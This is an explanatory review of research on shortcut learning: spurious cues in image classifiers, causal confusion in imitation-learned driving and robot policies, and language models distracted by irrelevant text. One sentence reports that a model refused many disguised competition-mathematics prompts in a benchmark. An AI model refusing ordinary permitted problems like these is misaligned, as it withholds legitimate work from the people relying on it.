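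*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) measured this fading in a model trained to classify online comments as toxic or not. The corrections from the majority of comments soon shrank almost to nothing. Those from the minority, where the spurious cue misled the model, started large but eventually faded too.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that a shortcut can completely prevent a network from learning the real rule. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard method of correcting a network batch by batch. In their model, each input is a list of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The right answer is "yes" if the first two numbers differ and "no" if they match. This rule is called exclusive or (XOR), and neither number is useful without the other. The third number is a spurious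 cue that agrees with the right answer in all but a share *λ* of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

As *d* grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue agrees with the answer and 0% where it conflicts, even with about as much training as would teach it the XOR rule if the cue were absent. Early in training, the network's responses to the cue and to the XOR rule both grow exponentially, but the response to the cue starts well ahead and soon determines nearly every prediction. Because the network then gets most examples right by a large margin, the training corrections shrink, and its response to the XOR rule stays tiny.

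The proof covers a two-layer network that starts from small random weights and trains on large batches of fresh examples. It also requires *λ* to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log *d* as *d* grows. Waterbirds doesn't meet the last two conditions, because the network trains on the same images many times and the share of conflict cases is fixed at 5%. In simulations with a large enough fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that the network eventually learned the XOR rule but also kept the shortcut, with different neurons handling each.

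### Networks that encode the bird but underuse it

A network might misclassify a gull in a forest because it cannot recognise gulls, or because it can but gives the forest more weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by showing their networks the same birds on plain grey backgrounds. A network trained on the usual mix, with 5% conflict cases, scored 73.8% on its worst group with the original backgrounds and 93.7% with grey ones. A network trained without conflict cases scored 38.4% and 94% respectively. Both had learned enough to identify the birds, but the original backgrounds were overriding what they had learned.

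These networks had already trained on ImageNet, so they may have been able to recognise birds from the outset. To avoid this, Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on two-part pictures. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which are easy to tell apart, and the bottom half showed something harder, such as a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The bottom half always determined the right answer. When the top half also matched that answer in every training picture, the networks scored 0% on pictures where the halves conflicted. A simple decoder could still use the networks' internal states to tell coats from dresses with high accuracy. It was less accurate with cars and trucks, which are much harder to learn than digits. When the halves agreed in only 95% or 99% of the training pictures, the decoder did almost as well as a network trained on the bottom halves alone.

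If the network's earlier layers already capture information about the bird, retraining only the last layer may be enough. That layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to reach an answer. In last-layer retraining, Kirichenko and colleagues keep the earlier layers, discard the last one and train a replacement on a small set of images in which all four combinations of bird and background are equally common. The background indicates the right answer only half the time in that set, so the new layer gives it little weight. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the new layer relies less on the background, which indicates the right answer on 95% of images like those in training.

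Retraining the last layer works less well in other cases. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture when it conflicts with shape, so they may label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised the share of such conflicts that the network decided by shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the altered images raised it to 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but leaves the network susceptible to spurious cues.

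One likely reason is that a new last layer can separate the bird from the background only if different features encode them. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks (2025)* examined individual neurons and found that networks separate spurious features only partially, and how much depends on the type of network. In the XOR proof, the network hardly learns the real rule, so a new last layer would presumably have little to recover.

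### Reweighting, invariance and generative classifiers

Reweighting attacks the problem during training, by making the conflict cases count for more. Sagawa and colleagues compared two versions. Upweighting draws images from the four groups equally often. Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimization, looks for the network parameters *θ* that minimise the loss on the worst group:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;(\text{average loss of the network on group } g)$$

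In practice the method gives each group a weight and keeps raising the weights of the groups with high losses.

Group DRO does not work if the network can fit every training image, because then no group has a high training loss. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which gender is a spurious cue for blond hair, group DRO and standard training both scored 41.1% on the worst group. With a strong penalty on large weights, which stops the network from memorising every image, group DRO reached 86.7% and standard training fell to 37.8%. Upweighting is less dependable than group DRO. On a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, upweighting scored 64.8% on the worst group, slightly below standard training at 66.4%, while group DRO scored 77.7%.

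Reweighting requires a background label for each image. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels (2022)*, group DRO scored 83% on the Waterbirds conflict cases when it had all the group labels. With only some of them, it did worse than standard training, which scored 60%. The groups must also account for the relevant differences between images. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets (2025)* kept the same four groups but changed the mix of species within a minority group. Most of the existing methods it tested lost accuracy on the worst group. One of them, PDE, slightly outscored the paper's own method on the original images, but its score dropped by about 34.7% on the changed ones.

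Invariant prediction uses environments instead of groups. Suppose one set of photographs comes from a coast, where the background matches the bird 95% of the time, and another comes from a wetland forest, where it matches 70% of the time. If bill shape is equally reliable in both, a method that keeps only equally reliable cues will keep bill shape and drop the background. Formally, a set of cues is invariant if the probability of each answer, given those cues, is the same in every environment. Researchers hope that such cues are causes of the answer, or at least will stay reliable in new places.

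The best-known version for neural networks, invariant risk minimization, looks for features for which the same simple predictor works best in every environment. Its results disappointed fairly soon, and *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations (2022)* cites work showing that the invariant risk minimization objective can fail to exclude non-causal features.

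Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, write that plain training still often beats these methods on realistic benchmarks. One reason they give is that the available environments usually don't reveal which cues are invariant. In the bird example, if the background predicted the right label 95% of the time in both collections, it would pass the test for invariance. The other is that invariant cues, even when known, may predict poorly in the environment where the classifier is used.

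Kostin and colleagues illustrate the second problem with skin cancer. A cautious model for a new population could use only the causes of the disease. But if some symptom indicates cancer equally well in both populations, leaving it out discards useful information. A few labelled cases from the new population can help show whether it does. For linear regression, they show that if the best candidate model's error is lower than its rivals' by Δ, a careful procedure can identify it with on the order of 1/Δ such cases, given plenty of data from the old population and some limits on how much the populations differ. No procedure can reliably do so with far fewer, and ordinary cross-validation may need on the order of 1/Δ². Ignoring constants, if the gap is 0.1, the careful procedure needs about ten cases and cross-validation may need about a hundred. Large shifts between populations tend to produce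 large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new population is very different.

Generative classifiers turn the problem around. A standard classifier estimates the probability of a label *y* given an image *x*. A generative classifier learns how probable the image would be under each label, then applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

A network trained this way has to keep learning after it has learned the background, because it must account for the whole picture, including the bird. Li and colleagues found that the corrections to the network did not shrink during training and were of similar size for majority and minority examples.

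On Waterbirds, the generative classifier scored 79.4% on the worst group, compared with 32.2% for standard training. It also had the best accuracy under distribution shift on the four other benchmarks tested, though on CelebA it only narrowly beat the next-best method, 69.4% to 68.9%. On tissue slides from a hospital not in the training data, it scored 90.8%, compared with 78.3% for standard training.

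These figures are lower than the earlier ones for Waterbirds because Li and colleagues trained every network from scratch and gave none of them information about backgrounds. Such differences in training are why results from different papers need to be compared with care.

| Method on Waterbirds | Source | Starting point | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Sagawa and colleagues | Pretrained | 97.0% | 63.7% |
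| Upweighting | Sagawa and colleagues | Pretrained | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | Sagawa and colleagues | Pretrained | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Standard training | Kirichenko and colleagues | Pretrained | 98.1% | 74.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Kirichenko and colleagues | Pretrained | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| Standard training | Li and colleagues | From scratch | 88.8% | 32.2% |
| Generative classifier | Li and colleagues | From scratch | 96.8% | 79.4% |

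Worst-group accuracy under standard training alone ranges from 32.2% to 74.9% across papers, so it makes sense to compare each remedy only with the baseline from the same paper. Last-layer retraining and group DRO do very well on this dataset if someone can label the backgrounds. The generative classifier is the most promising of these methods when nobody knows the spurious cue, which is probably more common.

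The generative approach averaged 79.8% accuracy on the toxic comments, compared with 90.6% for standard training. Classifying an image means running a large network many times for each possible label, which Li and colleagues say takes too much computation to be practical at present. The generative approach's advantage also depends on the real cue being consistent. In a toy problem with a real cue, a spurious one and a lot of noise, a generative method put almost no weight on the spurious cue after 16 examples. When the researchers made the real cue four times as variable, the generative method did worse than the standard one on both ordinary and conflict cases.

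The generative classifier has to learn more about each image than any other method in the table. It has to represent the background but relies on it less, which suggests that a system need not be ignorant of a spurious cue to avoid being misled by it.

### Does it help to remove the spurious cue?

Removing the background from training images worked well only when the test images also lacked backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network entirely on birds against plain grey, so it could not learn to rely on the background, but it also had no chance to learn to ignore one. It scored 95.5% on its worst group when the test birds were also on plain grey, but 75.2% when the test images had backgrounds, barely above the 73.8% for a network trained with misleading backgrounds.

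*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that deleting a spurious cue can do harm even when the cue adds no information. Suppose the right answer is *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂, where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the real cues, and the spurious cue is *s* = *z*₁ + *αz*₂ for some number *α*. Given *z*₁ and *z*₂, *s* is redundant. But the only training example has *z*₁ = 1, *z*₂ = 0, *s* = 1 and *y* = 2, so it provides no information about the effect of *z*₂.

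Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent tends to do in linear models. Without *s*, it gives *z*₁ a weight of 2 and *z*₂ a weight of 0. With *s*, it can split the work and give *z*₁ and *s* a weight of 1 each, which lowers the sum of squares from 4 to 2. Its prediction is then

$$\hat{y}=z_1+s=2z_1+\alpha z_2$$

For the test input *z*₁ = *z*₂ = 1, the right answer is 4, but the learner without *s* predicts 2. If *α* is 2, the learner with *s* correctly predicts 4. If *α* is −2, it predicts 0, and deleting *s* would have helped. Using the spurious cue amounts to guessing about something the training data did not determine, and the guess may be good or bad.

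Khani and Liang prove that knowing how a spurious cue relates to the answer, in both the training and test data, is not enough to guarantee that deleting the cue will reduce error. Balancing the data so that the cue and the answer are unrelated does not guarantee this either, because the effect of deletion also depends on how the real cues vary. The proofs apply to linear models with fewer training examples than cues. More training examples leave less of the model undetermined, and in an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between models with and without the cue shrank as examples were added.

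The same thing happened, on a modest scale, in networks trained on 1,000 labelled celebrity photographs to tell whether the person wore lipstick. The spurious cue was whether the person wore earrings, and deleting it lowered average accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. In a test on toxic comments, where the spurious cues were words for groups of people, such as "gay" or "black", average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%.

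### Deleted cues that survive

Deleting a cue does not always remove its influence. In the celebrity experiment, Khani and Liang deleted only a separate input that recorded whether the person wore earrings, and the earrings were still visible in the photograph.

They also describe a way to recover the cue's benefits in a model that never receives it. A model that uses the cue labels a large set of new examples, and a second model learns to reproduce those labels without the cue. In the linear case, the second model makes exactly the same predictions as the first because it can reconstruct the cue from the other features. On the celebrity photographs, the second model's accuracy was 83.2%, nearly that of the model with the cue. The effect was intentional here, but it shows that a model can behave as if it had a cue it never receives. Deleting an applicant's sex from a hiring system, for instance,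 does not guarantee that sex no longer affects its decisions.

Deleting one spurious cue can also increase reliance on another. Suppose two spurious cues and one real cue all equal 1 in a training example, and the answer is 2. A learner that fits this example with the smallest possible weights gives each cue a weight of two thirds. If one spurious cue is deleted, the weight on the other rises to 1. On the celebrity photographs, Khani and Liang compared a network that received both hair colour and earrings as extra inputs with one that received only earrings. When the earrings input could take its most misleading value, accuracy fell by 15.4 points in the network with both inputs and by 16.8 points in the network with earrings alone. The difference was small but in the direction they expected.

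### Causal cues in new places

A more principled version of the advice is to keep only the causes of the outcome being predicted, on the grounds that causes should work anywhere. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covered several domains, so they could train a model in one and test it in another. In every task, models that used all available features were more accurate than models that used only causal ones, both in the original domain and in the new one.

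The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy as the others when moved to a new setting. Letting an algorithm choose the causal features did not help, and neither did using methods designed for causal generalization. Nastl and Hardt conclude that practitioners "might as well train the best possible model on all available features."

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization (2025)* accepts the results but disputes their interpretation. Many of the non-causal features were stable across domains, so a model would benefit from using them. Several of the supposedly causal features were not stable, which breaks the assumption behind the advice. On this reading, the study doesn't refute the theory that causal predictors work well across domains when causal relationships stay fixed. But it still suggests that the theory is hard to apply by picking causes from a list,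 since the relationships in these datasets often did not stay fixed.

A study of intensive-care patients suggests the same conclusion. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care (2025)* proves that, under its assumptions, a model using only direct causes has the best worst-case performance. In the experiments, however, the version that used all the variables performed better.

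The most favourable recent evidence for causal methods comes from *CAFE (2026)*, which uses estimated causal relationships to guide the construction of new features. Under artificial shifts, its accuracy fell about a third to a quarter as much as that of the strongest methods guided by correlation. Those shifts left the causal mechanisms intact by design, which favours a causal method. The results on real data are more informative. When the data came from another state or a later year, *CAFE* kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of its original performance, while in two of the three shifts a rival guided by correlation did worse than the raw features alone. *CAFE* treats causal structure as a loose guide to building features, a milder policy than discarding everything that is not a cause, so its conflict with Nastl and Hardt is less direct than it may seem.

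### What an average can hide

All of these comparisons between domains use overall performance, which can hide failures on small groups. Waterbirds in forests make up 56 of 4,795 training images, or 1.2%, so a classifier could get every one of them wrong and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy. If a new domain contains few conflict cases, a model that relies on a spurious cue may score higher overall than one that doesn't, even though it misclassifies nearly all the cases where the cue is wrong.

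The celebrity photographs show how far the two measures can diverge. Deleting the earrings cue cost one point on average, but the groups fared very differently:

| Group | Share of images | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |

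Khani and Liang slightly lowered the model's average accuracy but raised its worst-group accuracy by almost 26 points. Which result matters more depends on the use. Average accuracy may be good enough for sorting holiday photographs, but a medical classifier that misclassifies about two thirds of the patients in a small group would be hard to defend.

This weakens Nastl and Hardt's practical advice, but it doesn't show that causal predictors would have treated small groups better in their 16 tasks. Deletion can also hurt a small group. When Khani and Liang removed the identity words from the comments, accuracy on harmless comments containing "gay" rose by 19 points, but accuracy on toxic comments containing it fell by 40. Some of that fall may reflect faulty labels, since annotators had marked a comment as toxic merely for saying that a user was gay. But some comments are toxic only because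 of the group they mention, and a model can't recognise these without the identity word.

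## Driving imitators that do worse when they see more

Imitation learning trains a system to copy an expert's actions. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, researchers record what the expert saw and did at each moment, then train a network to predict the action from the observation. This is similar to how the bird classifiers were trained, except that the network predicts steering and braking instead of labels. But unlike a classifier's answers, a driver's actions affect what it sees next. A cloned driver that drifts towards the kerb soon meets views that are missing from the recordings, so its own actions cause a distribution shift even on the same road in the same weather.

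### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two driving models trained on the same recordings. One is given the view through the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the other is given the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the recorded actions well, but the first learns to brake when the light is on, while the second has to rely on the view of the road. The first model treats an effect of braking as its cause, which is called causal confusion.

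Suppose a one-minute recording has ten frames a second, the driver brakes once, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends, so it matches the driver on 598 of 600 frames. On the road, a car that starts with its light off and follows this rule will never brake, because the light comes on only after the car brakes.

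The dashboard is only an illustration. De Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on MountainCar (a weak car has to get up a hill), a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations, but one network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, which in the Atari games was a small number drawn in the corner of the screen. Both networks predicted the expert's actions in unseen recordings almost perfectly. But when they took control, the networks with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward or never reached it. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's actions more accurately but scored lower.

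De Haan and colleagues also reprint results from Wang and colleagues, who trained driving models in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of the car's own recent path:

| Input | Perplexity on unseen recordings (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without past path | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

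The collision counts vary a lot (6.49 ± 5.72 against 3.38 ± 2.55), so the size of that gap is uncertain. But the model given less information did better on all three driving measures, despite doing worse on the prediction measure.

### Why the recordings cannot say which input to hide

Comparing models on recordings they haven't seen, the obvious way to choose inputs, would pick the wrong model both in the table above and in Pong.

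A cleverer idea is to test the inputs statistically. The brake light and the driver's braking go together because both depend on the moment before. So one can hold the previous moment fixed and ask whether an input still provides any information about the current action. If it does, it should be a cause. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, measuring information in bits:

| Input | Information about the action | Information left once the previous moment is known |
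|---|---|---|
| First real cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second real cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (spurious) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

The test would discard every input, and the spurious one scores slightly higher than the rest. This happens because the car's present state follows exactly from its previous state and the previous action. Once those are known, the present state adds no information, even though the expert relies on it. Many real scenes contain parts that change just as predictably.

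One could settle the matter by switching on the brake light while the road is clear and seeing whether the expert brakes. The recordings contain no such moment, because the light came on only when the expert braked. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner that correctly predicts the expert's response to every change of this kind must have identified the inputs the expert responds to.

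### Asking the expert or trying it out

With *n* inputs there are 2ⁿ choices of which ones to show, far too many to train a network for each. The remedy begins by training a single network on all of them. For each training example, de Haan and colleagues draw a random mask *G*, a list of *n* ones and zeros, and the network predicts the action as

$$\hat a=f(X\odot G,\;G)$$

Here *X* holds the inputs, and ⊙ multiplies each one by its entry in the mask, which sets the hidden ones to zero. The network also receives the mask, so it can tell a hidden input from one whose value really is zero. After training, fixing the mask gives a policy that uses only the chosen inputs.

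To find the best mask, the system can draw one, run the policy with it for a whole episode and record the total reward. A linear regression then estimates how much each input raises or lowers the reward, and later draws favour masks that show the helpful inputs. With 30 inputs there are over a billion masks, but the regression has only 31 numbers to estimate. The method assumes that each input helps or harms by a fixed amount, whatever else is visible.

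The other way is to ask the expert. The system runs a mixture of the policies to collect situations, then asks what the expert would do in those where the policies disagree most. It then favours masks whose policies match the answers. In the driving example, it would be very informative to ask about a situation with a pedestrian ahead and the brake light off.

On MountainCar and Hopper, both acting in the environment and asking an expert identified the true causes. Acting closed most of the gap in reward within tens of episodes, while GAIL, an imitation method that also practises in the environment, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. Asking closed only part of the gap, but DAgger, the usual method for querying an expert, needed hundreds of answers on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. In the Atari games, only acting helped.

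The method needs inputs that each describe one thing, and individual pixels don't. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which itself lowered performance somewhat. When they scrambled MountainCar's inputs so that each number mixed several quantities, the reward fell from −137 to −145 when the method used acting and from −140 to −165 when it used asking. Acting also requires running policies that rely on the wrong inputs, which is dangerous in traffic, though harmless in Pong.

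### Copying the last action

Past frames are harder to deal with than a dashboard light, because a driver needs them to tell how fast the car ahead is moving, which a single frame doesn't show. But comparing frames also reveals what the driver has just done.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car waiting at a red light. A policy that repeats the previous action matches the expert at every step except the one where the light has turned green and the expert sets off, so on the road it would wait forever. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) lists six studies in which imitators that saw past observations did worse than imitators that saw only the present one.

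Wen and colleagues tested for copying by measuring how well a small network could predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. In all six simulated robot tasks, the imitator was more predictable than the expert. One walker fell over because its right knee kept repeating its last movement, and some of the "half-cheetah" robots never started running.

Yet hiding the past would have hurt in most of these tasks, since imitators that saw two frames earned more than those that saw one in five of the six. For the half-cheetah, the rewards were 820 with two frames and −38 with one, against 1,336 for the expert. Wen and colleagues therefore removed only part of the information about the previous action. They trained a second network to predict the previous action from the current action and the policy's internal features, and trained the policy to make that prediction fail. Because the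 second network already has the current action, the policy isn't penalized for keeping information that the two actions share. Together with a general penalty on the amount of information in the features, this raised the half-cheetah's reward to 1,250 and Hopper's from 293 to 1,086. Trying to remove all information about the previous action gave only 795 and 322.

Prediction error can be a misleading guide to reward. On Hopper, a version without the general penalty had more than ten times the ordinary imitator's error in predicting unseen expert actions, but it earned more than twice as much reward.

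Newer robot policies often have the opposite fault of depending too little on their past actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, found that older regression-based policies depended on their previous actions more than the expert did, while diffusion policies depended on them much less. Diffusion policies form an action by repeatedly refining random noise. They still got worse with a longer history, so copying past actions can't be the only reason a longer history hurts performance.

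Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, attribute this problem to a shortage of recorded histories. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and a robot that fumbles a grasp three times soon has a history that no demonstrator produced. They tested four real-world tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers for a key. Success averaged 14.4% with the current frame alone and 12.8% with a full history. It rose to 53.6% when a vision-language model picked out a few key frames, such as the moment a drawer opened. In a simulated task, they trained a full-history policy to report how many buttons it had pressed, which was what it needed to remember. Its success fell from 56% to 19%, because what it learned about the demonstrations didn't carry over to its own attempts.

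*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that a model can get competitive driving scores from the car's own status and navigation instructions, with no view of the road. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) names causal confusion as the reason many systems perform much worse when actually driving than when matching recordings. Its system succeeded 48.64% of the time on a demanding simulated driving test, beating earlier methods.

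### Shortcuts in general-purpose robots

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many learn from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of over a million robot recordings from many separate collections. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, told three such models to put a spoon on a towel, and all three consistently picked up a Coke can instead. Both tasks were in the training data, but in different collections.

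Each collection tends to have its own cameras, rooms and tasks, so the look of a scene almost gives the task away, and a model can score well without using the instruction. Xing and colleagues put a number on this for two collections with no tasks or viewpoints in common. On a scale from 0 (no link between viewpoint and task) to 1 (a complete link), the strength of the link is

$$\frac{4}{C+4}$$

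where *C* adds up the variety of tasks and viewpoints within each collection, measured as entropy in bits. If each collection has one task and one viewpoint, *C* is 0 and the link is complete. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in every combination, *C* is 8 and the link falls to a third.

So variety helps only if the factors vary independently. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but tied each one to its own task, a small model's success on new combinations dropped to zero. A little data of the right kind helped much more. They fine-tuned π0, a widely used general-purpose policy, on two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint. When they swapped the viewpoints, it succeeded 20% of the time. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised this to 75% and eliminated the shortcut. Adding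 computer-generated images from the missing viewpoints instead raised it to 55%.

The result also depends on the model, not only on the data. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several models on the same two simulated tasks, again pairing each task with its own viewpoint. When the viewpoints were swapped, π0 attempted the task that had been paired with the viewpoint 99% of the time. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did, but it completed the right task in only 10% of trials.

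Gerigk and colleagues then added a classifier that tries to identify the task from the image features, and trained the visual part of the model so that the classifier would fail. π0's success in swapped trials rose from 0% to 48%, and the shortcut disappeared. A decoder could still identify the task from the image features, so the cue was still there but the model no longer relied on it. The results were worse for the related model π0.5. The shortcut remained in one of three training runs, and the model's average success on the original combinations fell from 66% to 45%. Gerigk and colleagues also used swapped trials to choose the strength of this training, so a team that doesn't know the shortcut in advance may see smaller gains.

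### Hide the input or vary the data?

The best case for hiding comes from Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* Most robot policies receive the robot's own joint angles or hand position as well as camera images. Zhao and colleagues trained π0 to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high, then changed the height. Each figure is the number of successes in 30 trials:

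| Policy | 72 cm | 80 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With position input | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| With random noise added to the position | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| Without position input | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Without position input, wide-angle cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The policy had tied its movements to absolute positions, and hiding those positions made it rely on its view of the table. This required no new demonstrations, but commands had to be expressed as movements relative to the hand's current position, and the result in the last row also required extra cameras.

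Removing the position input can also make a policy less robust to camera failure, which these trials couldn't reveal. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) compared policies with and without the input when a camera failed. In simulation with working cameras, the two versions of π0.5 did about equally well. When the main camera went black on a real robot, the version with the input succeeded in nine of ten trials and the version without it in none. When the wrist camera went black in simulation after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of episodes with the input and 28.7% without it.

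A compromise is to keep the input but stop it from dominating the training. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, found that policies with the position input did 15.8% worse than policies with vision alone. The position is the easier cue, and it held back learning from the images, as the backgrounds did with the birds. Lu and colleagues weakened the training updates from the position signal when the robot changes its motion and has to locate its target. The resulting policies outperformed those with vision alone, much as Parpart and colleagues found that giving a cue less weight beat ignoring it. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, instead trained policies to attend to the relevant parts of the image. On a stacking task with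 distracting objects, π0.5's success rose from 61% to 88%. This method also takes human labour, because people first have to mark the relevant regions in a large set of recordings.

Varied data leave every input available, but they take a lot of work to collect. Zhao and colleagues needed about five hours of demonstrations for each simple task at a single table height, and about 80 hours for folding a shirt. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), policies did better in unfamiliar places as the number of training environments grew. That experiment used 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, or 3,840 in total, all with a single object.

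Mark and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison, on a task of swapping mugs at a coffee machine. Extra demonstrations at first made the full-history policy worse. With enough of them, it matched the policy that saw only key frames, which had needed far less data. As with take-the-best, ignoring information helped most when data were scarce. Hiding an input therefore looks like the better choice when a team has few demonstrations and the robot will never need that input. If the robot may need it later, a small set of demonstrations that breaks the misleading link, like the ones with the third object, is probably better, provided the team knows which link to break.

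## Language models given irrelevant text or more time to reason

A language model has to work out what to ignore in each new prompt, because a sentence that is irrelevant to one question may be essential to the next. Its designers can't settle this before training, as a robot's designers can when they decide the robot will never need its joint angles. Many models also write out their reasoning before answering, and each extra step can bring in something irrelevant.

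### From school arithmetic to competition problems

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added irrelevant sentences to school arithmetic problems, and the accuracy of the models of the time fell sharply. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped, as did sampling several answers and taking the most common one. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built problems with precisely controlled distracting material. This material led models to choose the wrong steps and to make more arithmetic mistakes. Training on strong distractors made models more accurate, even on problems unlike those in the training data.

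These results mostly no longer hold. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer, stayed highly accurate on Shi's problems however long they reasoned.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tests early-2026 models on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, disguised in 13 ways. Three of the disguises interleave two problems, line by line, word by word or character by character, and the model must solve only one. Most of the others scramble or re-encode a single problem. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro held up well against most disguises, while open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the disguised prompts, so its score is weak evidence about distraction.

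Those results mix the effect of distraction with the difficulty of decoding the text. To separate the two, Golikov and colleagues also gave models several ordinary, unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Open-weight models of all sizes tested did worse on that problem than when they received it alone, while the leading commercial models were less affected. The proposed explanation is that a model's attention weights sum to one, so any weight on its earlier working is unavailable for the current problem. But an answer also counted as wrong if the model ran out of space, which could account for some of the decline.

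### Distractors that resemble the answer

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested 2025 models on 11 datasets, adding a random document, a random chat history, or a "near miss" that another model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. These are some of the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Task | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Near miss |
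|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Questions that draw on several documents | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| Retail customer service with tools | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

Performance on the mathematics problems drops only slightly, probably because each problem contains everything the model needs. When the task is to find facts in the surrounding text, the model can confuse a similar but wrong passage with the right one.

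Lee and colleagues report average falls of up to 80%, but they use the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can greatly reduce. The model with the 80% fall scored 0.8 on one customer-service task. An ordinary average of its 11 scores falls by about 45%, and Gemini's falls by 29% instead of the reported 38%.

Random documents lowered Gemini's score on a test of social bias only from 94.0% to 90.0%. The paper also reports that random text is enough to cause "misalignment", but the fall to 60.5% that it cites came from the near misses.

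### Filtering the prompt before answering

One remedy is to remove the irrelevant text first. In System 2 Attention, a method from 2023, the model rewrites the prompt to keep only what is relevant to the question, then answers from the rewritten version.

A word problem with an irrelevant detail might read, "Maya buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils. Her brother Leo is 9. She gives 10 pencils to a friend. How many pencils does she have left?" The answer is 48 − 10 = 38, but a model might wrongly subtract Leo's age as well and answer 29. With a filter, the first pass deletes the sentence about Leo, so the second pass works from a problem that doesn't include his age.

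If the third sentence instead reads "She gives Leo one pencil for each year of his age," the answer becomes 48 − 9 = 39, and the sentence about Leo's age is essential. A filter that still removes it as background makes the problem unsolvable. To avoid this, the first pass has to identify how the sentences connect, which is much of the work of solving the problem.

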